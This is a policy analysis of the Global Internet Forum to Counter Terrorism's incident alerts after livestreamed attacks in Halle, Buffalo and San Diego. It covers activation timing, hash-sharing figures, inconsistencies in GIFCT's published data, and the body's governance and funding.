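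Some of the footage also got past YouTube, a founding member of GIFCT. Four days after the attack, someone uploaded a neo-Nazi propaganda video there that included a clip of the Halle footage. The video stayed up for about 16 hours, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Clip from Halle Shooter's Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube*. The organization asked how this could happen if YouTube was checking uploads against the hash, but its article doesn't include an answer from YouTube. One plausible explanation is that a short clip inside a longer video has too few matching frames to trigger a match.

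In a paper for Victoria University of Wellington, Bromell calls Halle the "first test for the Christchurch Call", but he doesn't check the result independently. He repeats GIFCT's timeline and its judgement that the material had less impact, and notes that edited versions continued to appear on Telegram. He also leaves out the time zone, so a reader who takes the times as German would think GIFCT activated the CIP before the attack. Bromell thinks GIFCT appears to have made good progress since Christchurch, but he doubts that companies which answer mainly to their shareholders would monitor content consistently when doing so hurts their business.

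After Twitch removed the recording, it shared a hash of the video with GIFCT. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, said this seemed to have prevented the video from going viral. That may be true of the evening and the following day, but it can't explain why the video hadn't already spread widely on Facebook and YouTube during the afternoon, before anyone had shared a hash. The video may have started with a very small audience, since it had about five live viewers and Twitch didn't promote it.

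Hadley also criticised British newspapers for publishing images from the attack. Wagner reports that the Daily Mail used security-camera footage, which the CIP didn't cover, and pictures of the dead.

### Buffalo, May 2022

On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people and wounded three at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He too used Twitch. The best account of the response is *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) by Ofcom, the British regulator. Ofcom had a role because it already supervised video-sharing services established in the UK, including Twitch, TikTok and BitChute.

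About half an hour before the attack, the gunman invited people to a private server on the chat service Discord, where he had kept a diary, and 15 accepted. He also sent some people a link to his livestream. The stream lasted less than 25 minutes, and most of it showed him driving to the supermarket, according to The Root. At most 28 people watched any of it live.

| Eastern time | What happened |
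|---|---|
| About 30 minutes before the attack | The attacker sends the Discord invitations |
| Roughly two hours before the alert | The shooting begins, and Twitch ends the stream within two minutes |
| Exact time unknown | Copies of the stream appear on other services |
| 4:52 p.m. | GIFCT activates the CIP |
| After 4:52 p.m. | GIFCT alerts its members, the US government and its Independent Advisory Committee |
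| 6:04 p.m. | GIFCT publishes its first notice |
| 6:31 p.m. the next day | GIFCT closes the alert |

GIFCT had rehearsed this situation four days earlier, on 10 May, by simulating a CIP. In its notice, GIFCT (2022) said it activated the protocol because the attacker appeared to have produced and distributed a live video of attempted violence, which had then appeared on members' services. The notice doesn't give the time when GIFCT found the video, so it isn't clear how much of the two hours was spent searching for it and how much was spent deciding whether to activate the protocol.

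Members added about 870 visually distinct items to the database before the alert closed, including about 740 images and 130 videos. The fairest comparison with Halle is of videos alone, and Buffalo had three to four times as many versions. GIFCT took the total as a sign of significant efforts to produce variants.

### How the Buffalo footage escaped

Ending the stream couldn't remove a recording that somebody had already made. Ofcom thought a viewer had probably recorded the stream and passed it on, though this was unproven. Twitch told Ofcom that nobody had used the service's own tools to download or copy the stream.

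People then uploaded the recording to small file-sharing and video services, many of them outside GIFCT, and posted links on larger ones. Facebook told Ofcom that the recording spread on Facebook and Instagram mostly through links to copies hosted elsewhere. Video matching can't detect a link, and GIFCT's planned hashes of web addresses weren't ready yet. Even if Facebook deleted a post with a link, the video would still be online for others to link to. The company hosting the video had no access to GIFCT's hashes if it wasn't a member.

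Ofcom reports that millions of people saw the footage, which spread on services including Streamable, a video-hosting site. Ofcom doesn't give a count for any single copy, so the inquiry doesn't show how much of that audience came from one upload. But one copy that stays up could plausibly draw a huge audience when people on several large services share the same link.

Tech Against Terrorism could deal with the small hosts better because it can alert any service to a web address with terrorist content, including services outside GIFCT. By 19 May, five days after the attack, it had identified 105 unique copies of the stream and the attacker's manifesto on 26 services. Normally it flags only content from groups, people or attacks that democratic states or intergovernmental bodies have designated as terrorist. It waives this rule during a crisis under one of the three main protocols, as it did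 for Buffalo. The CIP therefore had some effect beyond GIFCT's membership, although a video can spread widely in five days.

New Zealand's government also warned affected communities at home about the coming news coverage and offered them support, because the gunman had copied large parts of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto. People sent videos of both attacks directly to victims of the Christchurch attack. Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent removal notices to services hosting the material, wherever they were. The Christchurch Call's unit in New Zealand held its own debrief with governments, companies and civil society groups.

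### The two official inquiries into Buffalo

Ofcom published its report on 12 October 2022 after more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers and governments. The report relied partly on what companies told Ofcom, which didn't use its formal powers or make formal findings of fact. Ofcom decided not to open enforcement investigations into Twitch, TikTok or BitChute.

Six days later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, released *Investigative Report on the role of online platforms* with the state's governor, Kathy Hochul. James focused more than Ofcom on how the gunman came to plan the attack. According to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022), she concluded that online platforms had first indoctrinated and radicalised him.

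Her investigators also looked for the material themselves. They found videos of the shooting 17 times on Reddit, seven times on Instagram and twice on Twitter, according to BuzzFeed News. They found the most links to the manifesto on Reddit (19) and the video site Rumble (14). By comparison, Meta automatically detected and removed about one million pieces of related content from Facebook and Instagram. The investigators' figures include only what they happened to find, so the figures are better evidence of which services had gaps than of how much material remained.

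James and Hochul thought even two minutes of live violence was too much. They proposed a version of broadcasters' "tape delay" for live streams, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*. They also wanted online services to take reasonable steps against violent criminal content in return for legal immunity for what users post.

Whether delaying the stream would have helped in Buffalo depends on how Twitch discovered the violence. If its software or staff could detect the violence as the stream arrived, a delay longer than two minutes might have kept every viewer from seeing the shooting. If Twitch relied on a viewer's report, the delay would have postponed the report too. Ofcom says Twitch uses automated detection, round-the-clock review and user reports, but doesn't say which caught this stream. In Halle, a short delay would have made almost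 no difference because nobody removed the recording for hours.

Ofcom preferred that services limit who can go live, and pointed to some that require a minimum number of followers. It also wanted services to let viewers report a stream easily, without logging in or sending an email, and to have enough moderators to act on the reports. BitChute later improved its safety measures after Ofcom raised concerns about them, as Ofcom (2023) announced.

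Ofcom's report is less consistent about the value of the protocols. Its summary credits them with a notable impact on the spread of such footage since Christchurch, and some of the experts Ofcom interviewed thought GIFCT's database and the CIP had contributed significantly. But its comparison of Buffalo with the Memphis shootings of September 2022 concludes that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread". GIFCT activated the CIP both times, but the Buffalo footage spread much further, which Ofcom attributes to a small group of committed supporters who promoted it.

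The Memphis comparison is good evidence that supporters affect how far an attack video spreads. Because both attacks got an alert, the comparison can't show how far either video would have spread without one, so it is weak evidence that alerts make no difference.

### San Diego, May 2026

Two attackers killed three people, including a security guard, at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026, and then killed themselves nearby. They streamed the attack live, and their writings named the Christchurch attacker as a model. Details of the stream became public on 31 August, when a district attorney in North Carolina announced charges against a 17-year-old girl. Newsday's *DA says a teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream has...* (2026) reports the district attorney's allegation that she recorded the stream, spread it and published the attackers' manifesto. A grand jury indicted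 her on three counts of murder, for aiding and abetting, and one of conspiracy.

The attack tested the alert types that GIFCT had introduced eight months earlier. GIFCT used a PCI, its alert for attacker-made content (GIFCT, 2026).

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 May, exact time not in GIFCT's summary | The attackers stream the attack, and someone records it |
| 19 May, 11:18 a.m. | GIFCT activates the PCI |
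| After 11:18 a.m. | GIFCT alerts its members, the US government and its Independent Advisory Committee |
| 19 May, 11:51 a.m. | GIFCT publishes its first notice |
| 21 May, 8:57 a.m. | GIFCT closes the alert |

GIFCT's summary does not give the times when the stream ended or when copies first appeared elsewhere. Activation came at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time (8:18 a.m. in San Diego) on the day after the attack, so the delay was at least eight hours. It was probably much longer, because Newsday reports that the guard's lockdown helped protect 140 children, which suggests that the attack happened during the day. If it began between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, the delay was about 14 to 24 hours.

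That is slow compared with Buffalo, and the reason isn't public. The Board may have taken a long time to decide, or GIFCT may not have found the footage until the morning. GIFCT's staff and members were exchanging information about the attack before the activation, so members may have been informed overnight, but they couldn't use an alert to share hashes of the footage.

GIFCT could have started with an Incident Advisory while the facts were unclear. Its public log lists only a PCI for San Diego, so there is no sign that it did, though the log might show only the final type. GIFCT notified the public faster under the new system, issuing a notice 33 minutes after activation for San Diego, compared with 72 minutes for Buffalo.

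Little is known about how far the San Diego footage spread. Members added about 110 visually distinct items to the database, but GIFCT doesn't divide them into images and videos. Neither GIFCT's summary nor Newsday's report names the service that carried the stream or gives the number of viewers. White supremacists online celebrated the attack and condemned the attackers, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, so there was an interested audience. The alert stayed open for almost 46 hours, nearly twice as long as in Buffalo, possibly because people kept trying to upload new versions.

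If the allegation against the girl is true, the San Diego footage also got out in a way that moderation could hardly have prevented. According to the charges, she was working with the attackers. Someone waiting for a stream to begin can record it from the first second, and cutting the stream off quickly only makes the recording shorter.

### Speed, reach and the first copies

The table compares the three responses, with gaps where nobody has published a figure.

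| | Halle, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 | San Diego, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stream** | Ran for 35 minutes; recording stayed up for nearly six hours | Ended within two minutes of the first violence | No published duration |
| **Live viewers** | About 5 | 28 or fewer | No published figure |
| **How copies escaped** | From Twitch, by the time GIFCT learned of the video | Probably through a viewer's recording | Through a viewer's recording, according to the prosecutor |
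| **Attack to activation** | About 7 hours | About 2 hours | At least 8 hours, probably 14 to 24 |
| **Length of alert** | 22 hours 8 minutes | 25 hours 39 minutes | 45 hours 39 minutes |
| **Distinct items hashed** | 36 videos | About 870, including 130 videos | About 110 |
| **Known reach** | 2,200 views on Twitch; 53,000 on Telegram | Millions of people across services | No published figure |

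Twitch and GIFCT both responded far faster in Buffalo than in Halle, yet the Buffalo footage reached a much larger audience. Twitch's intervention may still have limited how many people saw the shooting live and how long any recording could be. But supporters need only one copy to spread the footage, and in Buffalo they had one even though no more than 28 people watched live.

The size of the live audience is therefore a poor guide to how widely a video will spread. A better early sign might be whether copies have reached services that don't check shared hashes, and whether people on larger services are linking to those copies.

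### What the alerts added

Twitch ended the Buffalo stream about two hours before the CIP began. It also removed the Halle recording before GIFCT activated the protocol, and was responsible for how long the removal took. Each alert began after the attack was over, so none could have stopped a live broadcast.

GIFCT's alerts changed how companies shared material with each other. After the Halle attack, the activation brought hashes of the video and its variants into the shared database under a dedicated label, so other members could find them quickly. After the Buffalo attack, the activation let members add hundreds of images and videos that any one company might have taken much longer to find. The alerts also formally notified governments, although GIFCT hasn't published what any government did with that information.

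Meta's million removals after Buffalo are harder to attribute to hash sharing. Its software could have matched uploads to its own hashes or to those from other members, and the published figure combines all automatic detections. To separate the two, Meta would have to report how many matches came from other companies' hashes and when it received them.

The drop in uploads at the end of an alert has the same problem. GIFCT closed the Halle alert after attempts to upload the material fell significantly. Blocking probably discouraged some people, but interest in most news also fades within a day.

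Members worked without a formal alert for about seven hours in the Halle case and about two in the Buffalo case. During those hours, only their own moderators and software, helped at most by informal messages between companies, could have kept the footage off their services.

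## What does the record of activations since 2019 show?

GIFCT started 63 alerts between March 2019 and 10 November 2026, and 28 of them came in 2026. GIFCT lists them in a public log that gives the place, date and type of each. The log is good evidence of how often and where GIFCT acts. It has no figures for how far any footage spread, so readers can learn little from it about whether the alerts work.

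### Alerts by year, type and region

In the table, "with hash sharing" covers the CIP, the Content Incident and the PCI, the three activation types that let members add an attacker's own footage to the shared database. The 2019 row includes Christchurch, which GIFCT counts as a prototype. Europe includes Russia but not Türkiye.

| Year | All alerts | With hash sharing | Without hash sharing | United States | Europe | Elsewhere |
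|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| **Total** | **63** | **23** | **40** | **19** | **20** | **24** |

Until 2024, GIFCT never started more than seven alerts in a year. It started 14 in 2025 and twice as many in 2026 by early November. GIFCT told its members that the number of activations in 2026 was a record.

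The alerts also shifted away from the United States, where attacks led to 17 of the 35 alerts up to the end of 2025 but only two of the 28 in 2026. The 2026 alerts cover 18 countries, compared with seven the year before. Six followed attacks in Southeast Asia, all between June and October, and two followed attacks in Mexico, the first alerts for Latin America.

The log is a poor record of terrorism in general. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for only three alerts in more than seven years, one each in Somalia, Niger and South Africa. GIFCT responds to attacks with an online element that concerns its members, so an insurgency can kill many people without appearing in the log.

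### Why the number rose

The increase of 14 alerts from 2025 to 2026 came entirely from two types. Alerts for attackers' footage rose from two to ten, and DFIs, for attackers with a large online presence but no footage, rose from one to seven. GIFCT started 11 alerts for unclear or open-ended events in each year, counting the old Incidents and the new IAs together in 2025.

Wider criteria probably explain much of the rise in DFIs, a type that didn't exist before September 2025. Some of the attacks might have qualified as Incidents under the old rules, but a place and a date aren't enough to tell how many.

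Changes to the alert framework are a weaker explanation for the rise in PCIs. GIFCT already had alerts for attackers' footage, and used them only 13 times from 2019 to the end of 2025. The PCI has a looser definition than the CIP, so a few of the ten might not have qualified before, but this effect would have to be very large to turn two alerts into ten. Alerts had also begun to increase before the new framework. GIFCT started six alerts under the old types in the first eight months of 2025, more than in any full year except 2022.

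There is outside evidence that attacks themselves increased. *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, a December 2026 analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted at least 22 imitative school attacks that the institute connects with this online subculture, in 15 countries from August to October 2026. In the same months of 2025 there were three outside the United States, and the institute saw no apparent increase inside it.

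GIFCT's log follows the same pattern. It has 13 alerts for August to October 2026, all outside the United States, compared with one non-US alert in the same months of 2025. Six of the ten PCIs of 2026 came in under six weeks, from 14 September to 21 October. At least one concerned a school in Romania, where Agerpres' *Bistrița-Năsăud* (2026) reports that a 13-year-old pupil attacked a teacher and another child. GIFCT's log and the institute's list may not contain the same attacks, though, and the institute counted only those connected to one subculture.

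Growth in membership could also produce more alerts, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase. Under the old rules, which GIFCT repeated in its notice for Volgograd, an attacker's material had to be on a member's platform or bound to arrive there. Each new member makes that condition easier to meet. TikTok, where some participants in the subculture are active, joined GIFCT in 2025, as did Snap and Roblox. But membership grew by a third, from 33 at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025), to 44 in November 2026, while the annual number of alerts rose more than fivefold. The larger services that joined could have more effect than the number of new members suggests.

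Most plausibly, more attackers produced footage in 2026, and GIFCT also began to issue alerts for attacks it would previously have handled through informal messages. Comparing the number of alerts with the number of attacks that GIFCT and its members discussed would test this better. In 2025, 14 of 113 such attacks led to an alert, or about one in eight. A similar share in 2026 would mean that attacks increased, while a much higher share would mean that GIFCT lowered its threshold or began to find more cases that met it.

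### Where GIFCT's own figures disagree

GIFCT said that it activated the framework seven times in 2024, but the log has only five entries for that year. GIFCT's later count of 35 activations by the end of 2025 supports the log, because the yearly entries add up to 35 with five for 2024 and would add up to 37 with seven. GIFCT may have counted something in the earlier report that it later left out, but it hasn't explained the difference.

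The dates are unreliable too. GIFCT's annual report for 2025 puts the activation for an attack in Eskişehir, Türkiye, on 12 August 2024 in one place and on 21 August in another. The log dates the San Diego alert to 18 May 2026 and the Montreal alert to 22 June, but GIFCT's notices put each activation a day later. The log's date for San Diego is the date of the attack, so response times calculated from the log would sometimes leave out the delay between attack and activation.

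GIFCT labels the times of its alerts "EST" all year, but it evidently means New York time, which in summer is an hour ahead of Eastern Standard Time. In September 2026, GIFCT announced that it had activated an alert for Banga, in the Philippines, at 3:00 p.m. "EST". The web page's publication time is equivalent to 2:16 p.m. Eastern Standard Time, which would be before the activation if the label were correct. This doesn't affect how long an alert lasted, but reading "EST" literally in summer would add an hour's error to a comparison with local news reports.

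The hash figures contain a more serious discrepancy. In its notice for the Moscow Oblast attack of December 2025, GIFCT reported that members had added about 6,681 "visually distinct items" to the database. Two weeks later, according to GIFCT's annual report, the database held 6,652 hashes for the same attack. Every item needs at least one hash, so there can't be more items than hashes unless members had already deleted some. More likely, somebody counted hashes and called them items. If so, the alert looks far bigger than the others only because GIFCT used a different unit.

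### The PCIs of 2026

The table covers nine of the ten PCIs of 2026. The tenth, for Bistrița, comes up below. Activation times are local to the attack.

| Attack | Activation, local time | Length of alert | Time to first public notice | Distinct items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trescore Balneario, Italy | 27 March, 2:20 p.m. | 32 h 20 min | 1 h 6 min | 45 |
| San Diego, US | 19 May, 8:18 a.m. | 45 h 39 min | 33 min | 110 |
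| Montreal, Canada | 23 June, 5:38 a.m. | 34 h 29 min | 3 h 52 min | 6 |
| Schongau, Germany | 8 July, 9:22 p.m. | 23 h 6 min | 8 min | 4 |
| Zagreb, Croatia | 14 September, 8:04 p.m. | 22 h 42 min | 36 min | 3 |
| Banga, Philippines | 19 September, 3:00 a.m. | 71 h 32 min | 30 min | 3 |
| Rome, Italy | 21 September, 9:11 p.m. | 23 h 8 min | 19 min | 42 |
| Umhlali, South Africa | 13 October, 6:15 p.m. | 25 h 30 min | 30 min | 4 |
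| Kuching, Malaysia | 21 October, 8:46 p.m. | 31 h 8 min | 29 min | 826 |

Most of these alerts involved very little material. The median is six items, and members added only three or four in Zagreb, Schongau and Umhlali. GIFCT reported 826 for Kuching, about four-fifths of the total for all nine. People may have made far more versions of the Kuching footage, or the figure may be another count of hashes, as seems to have happened with Moscow Oblast. There is no separate hash figure for Kuching to check this.

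A small number has at least two explanations. The companies may have caught the footage before anyone had much time to edit it, which would be a success, or hardly anyone may have wanted to share it, in which case the alert made little difference. Figures for blocked uploads would show which is right.

The length of an alert is no better as a measure of spread. The longest of the nine, for Banga, had only three items. GIFCT activated it on a Friday in US time and closed it on the Monday, so the weekend may have delayed its closure. GIFCT does sometimes close alerts on weekends, though, as it did on a Saturday for Trescore Balneario.

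Public notification has improved, but only for alerts about attackers' footage. Half of these notices appeared within about 30 minutes of activation, whereas GIFCT took more than six hours to announce the Moscow Oblast alert the previous December. GIFCT lists three IAs after the Kuching attack, in Jordan, France and Poland. Its *News & Updates* shows no notice for any of them up to 19 November, so the public record of those alerts consists of one line in the log.

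### How long GIFCT took to start an alert

GIFCT's notices don't give the time of the attack or the time when someone first found the footage. The delay was probably 14 to 24 hours for San Diego, and a rough minimum can be estimated for two other alerts.

GIFCT activated the Montreal alert at 5:38 a.m. local time on 23 June. If the log's date of 22 June is the date of the attack, as it is for San Diego, the alert began more than five and a half hours after the attack.

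The attack in Bistrița had happened by late morning. The file name of the picture in Agerpres' report dates it to 11:29 a.m. on 19 October. GIFCT seems to have activated its PCI at 12:24 p.m. in New York, or 7:24 p.m. in Romania, about an hour before it published a notice. That would put the activation at least about eight hours after the attack. GIFCT closed the alert at 4:47 p.m. New York time the next day, after a little over 28 hours.

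These estimates are crude, but they suggest that the delay of about two hours in Buffalo was unusually short. They don't show that GIFCT was slow to decide in the other cases. An attacker's video may surface hours after the violence, such as when a recording moves from a private chat to a public service, and GIFCT can't activate a PCI before then. In Halle, most of the seven hours passed before GIFCT learned that a video existed. Readers could judge GIFCT's speed fairly only if it published the time when the first member found the footage, as it did for Halle but hasn't in its 2026 notices.

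### Hashes for each attack

GIFCT has published how many hashes in the database carried a label for each attack at the end of 2025.

| Attack | Year | Hashes | Share of all attack-labelled hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | 2022 | 119,764 | 39.5% |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 2019 | 90,772 | 29.9% |
| Buffalo, US | 2022 | 46,280 | 15.3% |
| Halle, Germany | 2019 | 32,258 | 10.6% |
| Moscow Oblast, Russia | 2025 | 6,652 | 2.2% |
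| Memphis, US | 2022 | 3,703 | 1.2% |
| Eskişehir, Türkiye | 2024 | 1,378 | 0.5% |
| Volgograd, Russia | 2024 | 840 | 0.3% |
| Levittown, US | 2024 | 757 | 0.2% |
| Glendale, US | 2020 | 572 | 0.2% |
| Pirkkala, Finland | 2025 | 99 | Under 0.1% |
| Perry, US | 2024 | 41 | Under 0.1% |
| Louisville, US | 2023 | 3 | Under 0.1% |

Four attacks account for 95 percent of these hashes. Udaipur has more than Christchurch, even though GIFCT declared it only a Content Incident, its middle alert level at the time. Louisville has three hashes, although the gunman live-streamed the attack and GIFCT declared its highest level of alert. The alert level evidently does not indicate how much material members will store.

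Part of the gap must reflect real differences in how hard people worked to spread the footage. Members added about 870 distinct items during the Buffalo alert and about 50 during the Memphis alert (49 videos and one image; GIFCT, 2022). Ofcom thought a committed group of supporters explained why the Buffalo footage spread further.

But the number of hashes also depends on how members create them. A company that stores an exact hash for every copy it catches can add thousands for what looks to a viewer like the same video. Members added 36 distinct videos during the Halle alert, and the database now has more than 32,000 hashes for that attack. Memphis has about 74 hashes for every item added during the alert, compared with an average of about six across the whole database. Some of the extra hashes probably belong to versions that appeared later, but it's unlikely that there were enough of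 these to explain the Halle figure.

The number of hashes also depends on the age of the event. The shares that Bromell collected in July 2020 imply about 6,000 hashes for Halle and 20,000 for Christchurch. By the end of 2025, each had four to five times as many. Hashes had by then accumulated for almost seven years for Christchurch and seven months for Pirkkala, so a comparison of their totals partly reflects that difference in age.

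Deletions also affect the totals. Three hashes for Louisville might mean that the companies stopped the video at once, that nobody tried to repost it, or that members added more hashes and removed them later. GIFCT doesn't say which, and it doesn't explain the total for Udaipur, which one member could have raised considerably by adding exact hashes in bulk. These figures therefore don't rank the incidents by audience size.

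### Attacks outside the strongest alert

Two attacks in December 2025 show that the type of alert depends on whether the attacker produced the footage. On 14 December, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and GIFCT responded with an IA. Two days later, an attacker in Moscow Oblast live-streamed the stabbing of one person, and GIFCT started a PCI. The Sydney attack was far deadlier and received much more attention worldwide, but the widely shared footage of it came from witnesses.

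GIFCT hasn't published its reasons for choosing an IA for Sydney. But a PCI needs footage made by an attacker, and the facts are normally unclear in the first hours of a mass shooting with more than one gunman.

The killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in Orem, Utah, on 10 September 2025 is a harder case for the rule. A gunman shot him in front of a large audience, some of whom filmed it. Close-up video appeared in the feeds of people who didn't want to see it. GIFCT again issued an IA, so members couldn't use the alert to exchange hashes of the video. It hasn't given specific reasons for this decision either.

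An attacker's own footage usually serves as propaganda, and spreading it completes part of his plan, although who filmed the attack makes little difference to viewers. Witnesses' footage can be valuable in ways that an attacker's seldom is. In Sydney, it showed a bystander wrestling a gun from one of the attackers, and in Orem, it was evidence about a political killing that millions of people were arguing about. A shared list of witnesses' videos would give a small group of companies strong influence over what the public could see of such events.

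These are good reasons to keep bystander footage out of the shared database, but not out of the alerts. Companies may still want to add a warning screen to a clip, restrict it to adults or stop it from playing automatically, and they could use hashes to find copies. But if one company shares a hash so that others can add a warning, another could use it to delete a journalist's report.

Some of those who attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 filmed themselves, and their recordings spread online, so on a literal reading the attack could have met the four conditions of the CIP. GIFCT used an Incident instead, listing the location as Sderot, and the attack isn't among the 13 for which it had enabled hash sharing by the end of 2025. The log contains no explanation, but one plausible reason is that GIFCT had designed the CIP for a single attack with a recognisable end. An alert that closes when the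 violence is over and uploads decline doesn't suit a war, in which new footage arrives every day from armed groups, soldiers, governments and civilians.

After the decision, members could still share hashes of propaganda that met the database's ordinary tests, but judging each item against those tests takes longer than approving everything an attacker made during one event.

An unclear motive, by contrast, seems to be less of an obstacle in practice than the written criteria suggest. GIFCT had raised questions about motive after the Memphis shootings, but it still used the CIP after attacks on a bank in Louisville in 2023 and a school in Perry, Iowa, in 2024. Its current notices call every case a "violent extremist event", including the one in Bistrița, where prosecutors opened a case for attempted murder. That label suggests more certainty about motive than the Romanian charge does, although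 a child's attack at school may well imitate extremist violence, and GIFCT may know things about the pupil that it can't publish.

Companies that join GIFCT receive its alerts, but aren't necessarily connected to its hash database. Streamable, one of the services that hosted the Buffalo footage in 2022, joined in 2024. GIFCT doesn't include it among the companies that had connected to the database, or were connecting, at the end of 2025. If a similar attack happened, Streamable would be alerted at the same time as YouTube, but might have to recognise the video without the shared hashes.

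### What would count as success

GIFCT intends an activation to help platforms learn of the content and respond sooner, reduce the content's circulation, and improve communication among companies, governments and civil society. The public evidence is strongest for improved communication. GIFCT told the affected government about every PCI in the table and has promised a debrief after each. Members have also praised the exchange of information, but they did so in GIFCT's annual report, where dissatisfied companies have little reason to complain.

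For the other two goals, GIFCT had help in deciding what to measure. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online*, which a working group of companies, officials, academics and civil society groups produced in 2023, proposes ways to assess a response under six headings:

- communication during the incident;
- qualitative signs of transparency;
- figures that a company can track during an incident and later publish;
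- whether the response respected human rights;
- the handling of bystander footage;
- how widely content spread.

The group accepted that no single set of figures would suit every platform. For example, a file-sharing site may record how often people downloaded a video but not who saw the link, and a social network may record views but not what happened after a user saved a copy.

In the chapter on communication, Nusrat Farooq of GIFCT sorts messages by urgency. During an attack and for about 24 hours afterwards, responders should contact only those who need to act or have information to share. They should update a selected wider group after 24 to 36 hours, and a public account can follow. The handbook also puts accuracy ahead of speed. By that standard, a delay of some hours isn't necessarily a failure if GIFCT used the time to establish that the footage was real and came from the attacker.

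GIFCT's figures have since become less detailed in one respect. It divided the new items for Buffalo and Memphis into images and videos, but gave only a total for the PCIs of 2026. It does publish sooner. The Memphis summary came out three months after the attack, and GIFCT promised to publish faster. Most summaries in 2026 appeared within about a day of the alert closing.

No independent study has measured how much an activation reduces the spread of an attacker's footage. Ofcom's comparison of Buffalo and Memphis comes closest, but both attacks had an alert. Comparing attacks that had a PCI with attacks that had none would be misleading, because GIFCT starts a PCI only when footage is circulating. The attacks with alerts would tend to have more copies online, so the alerts would appear to increase the spread.

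### The missing comparison

A more useful study would use companies' internal records to estimate what each company would have caught alone. Suppose company B blocks 1,000 uploads of a video during an alert. Of these, 700 match hashes that B made itself. The other 300 match only hashes from other members, but B's moderators later find the same versions themselves, early enough that B would have caught 100 of the 300 without the shared hashes. Sharing therefore stopped 200 uploads that B would have missed, and B would have caught the other 800 anyway. These numbers are invented, but companies could calculate real ones if they recorded who supplied each hash, when it arrived and when their own staff first identified that version.

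The study would also need to estimate how many views the blocked uploads would have received. Blocking two hundred uploads might achieve very little if ten people would have watched each, or a great deal if one of them would have reached a million. Researchers could base the estimate on copies that got through at the same company during the same hours.

As GIFCT grows, companies connect to its database at different times. Researchers could also compare how quickly a service removed attackers' footage before and after it connected, then compare that change with the change at services that hadn't connected yet. Attacks differ too much for one case to be conclusive, but ten PCIs in a year would make this comparison more realistic than it was when GIFCT activated one or two. Companies still outside the database would have to cooperate, since they would supply the baseline.

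Any such study should count mistakes along with successes. If companies used the shared hashes to remove 200 copies posted by supporters but also 50 news reports, the benefit would look smaller than if they had removed only the 200 copies. The companies already have some of this information in their appeal records, but those records leave out people who never appealed, so a researcher would also have to check a random sample of the matches by hand.

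## Who runs the system, who pays and who can check it?

The companies that hold the records for such a study also govern and fund GIFCT. In 2026, five of them sit on its Operating Board: Meta, Microsoft, YouTube, Discord and Twitch. Outsiders can advise the Board and take part in some debriefs, but they can't inspect the hash-sharing database.

### The Operating Board

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats on GIFCT's Board because they founded the organization. The wider membership elects up to two more companies each year, according to GIFCT's *Governance*, and chose Discord and Twitch in December 2025 (GIFCT, 2025). YouTube chaired the Board in 2025 and Meta chairs it in 2026.

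Both elected companies have direct experience of these attacks. Twitch carried the Halle and Buffalo streams, and the Buffalo gunman kept his diary on Discord. That experience is useful, but Twitch could have to vote on an alert about a stream that its own moderators had missed. GIFCT's public description of the Board includes no rule about a company stepping aside in such a case.

In 2021, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that GIFCT had hired to assess its effect on human rights, recommended that the Board expand beyond the founders. GIFCT's advisory committee gave the same advice. The Board did not change its rules until 2024, and the first elected companies took their seats for 2026.

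With three of the five seats, the founders could still win a simple majority vote alone. GIFCT opened another elected seat in 2026, and candidates presented themselves at its annual forum that autumn. Voting had not ended as of 19 November. If members fill all the seats, the founders will hold three of six. The effect of that change depends on the Board's voting rule, which GIFCT hasn't published.

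### Who can join

Only technology companies can become members. GIFCT requires six things of them:

1. A public policy that explicitly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity.
2. A way for users to report content and to appeal against moderation decisions.
3. Some use of automated moderation tools, or an interest in the hash-sharing database or similar technology.
4. Regular public reports that include the number of takedowns.
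5. A public commitment to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states must protect human rights and companies must respect them.
6. Support for civil society groups that challenge terrorism and violent extremism.

A company that doesn't yet meet GIFCT's criteria can still apply. GIFCT's staff then help it write the missing policies for free, and review its human rights commitments once it meets the criteria. In 2025, six companies made a public human rights commitment while working with the staff, and three published their first transparency report. These steps benefit the users of those services regardless of how well the alerts work.

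GIFCT, its members and its Board must all confirm a new member, so existing members have a say over whether a competitor gets the alerts. A small service that hosts a lot of attack footage may fail the membership criteria or never apply, even though an alert would be most useful there. GIFCT has to choose between reaching such services and keeping out companies that might misuse what they receive, and its criteria give more weight to preventing misuse.

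### Dues and the budget

GIFCT's founders have funded it from the start, and other members began contributing in 2021, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*. In 2025 GIFCT made dues compulsory, saying this would make its finances more sustainable and equitable. It sorts members into tiers, but its report for that year gives neither the price of each tier nor the amount any company paid.

The change followed three years in which GIFCT spent more than it received. The table's figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Grantable's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc*, which compiles US tax filings. The 2025 figures come from GIFCT and count only contributions, so they are only roughly comparable with those for earlier years.

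| Year | Income | Spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,765,462 | $4,099,077 | −$333,615 |
| 2023 | $3,270,629 | $4,195,067 | −$924,438 |
| 2024 | $3,207,102 | $3,305,431 | −$98,329 |
| 2025 | $3,760,921 | $3,239,223 | +$521,698 |

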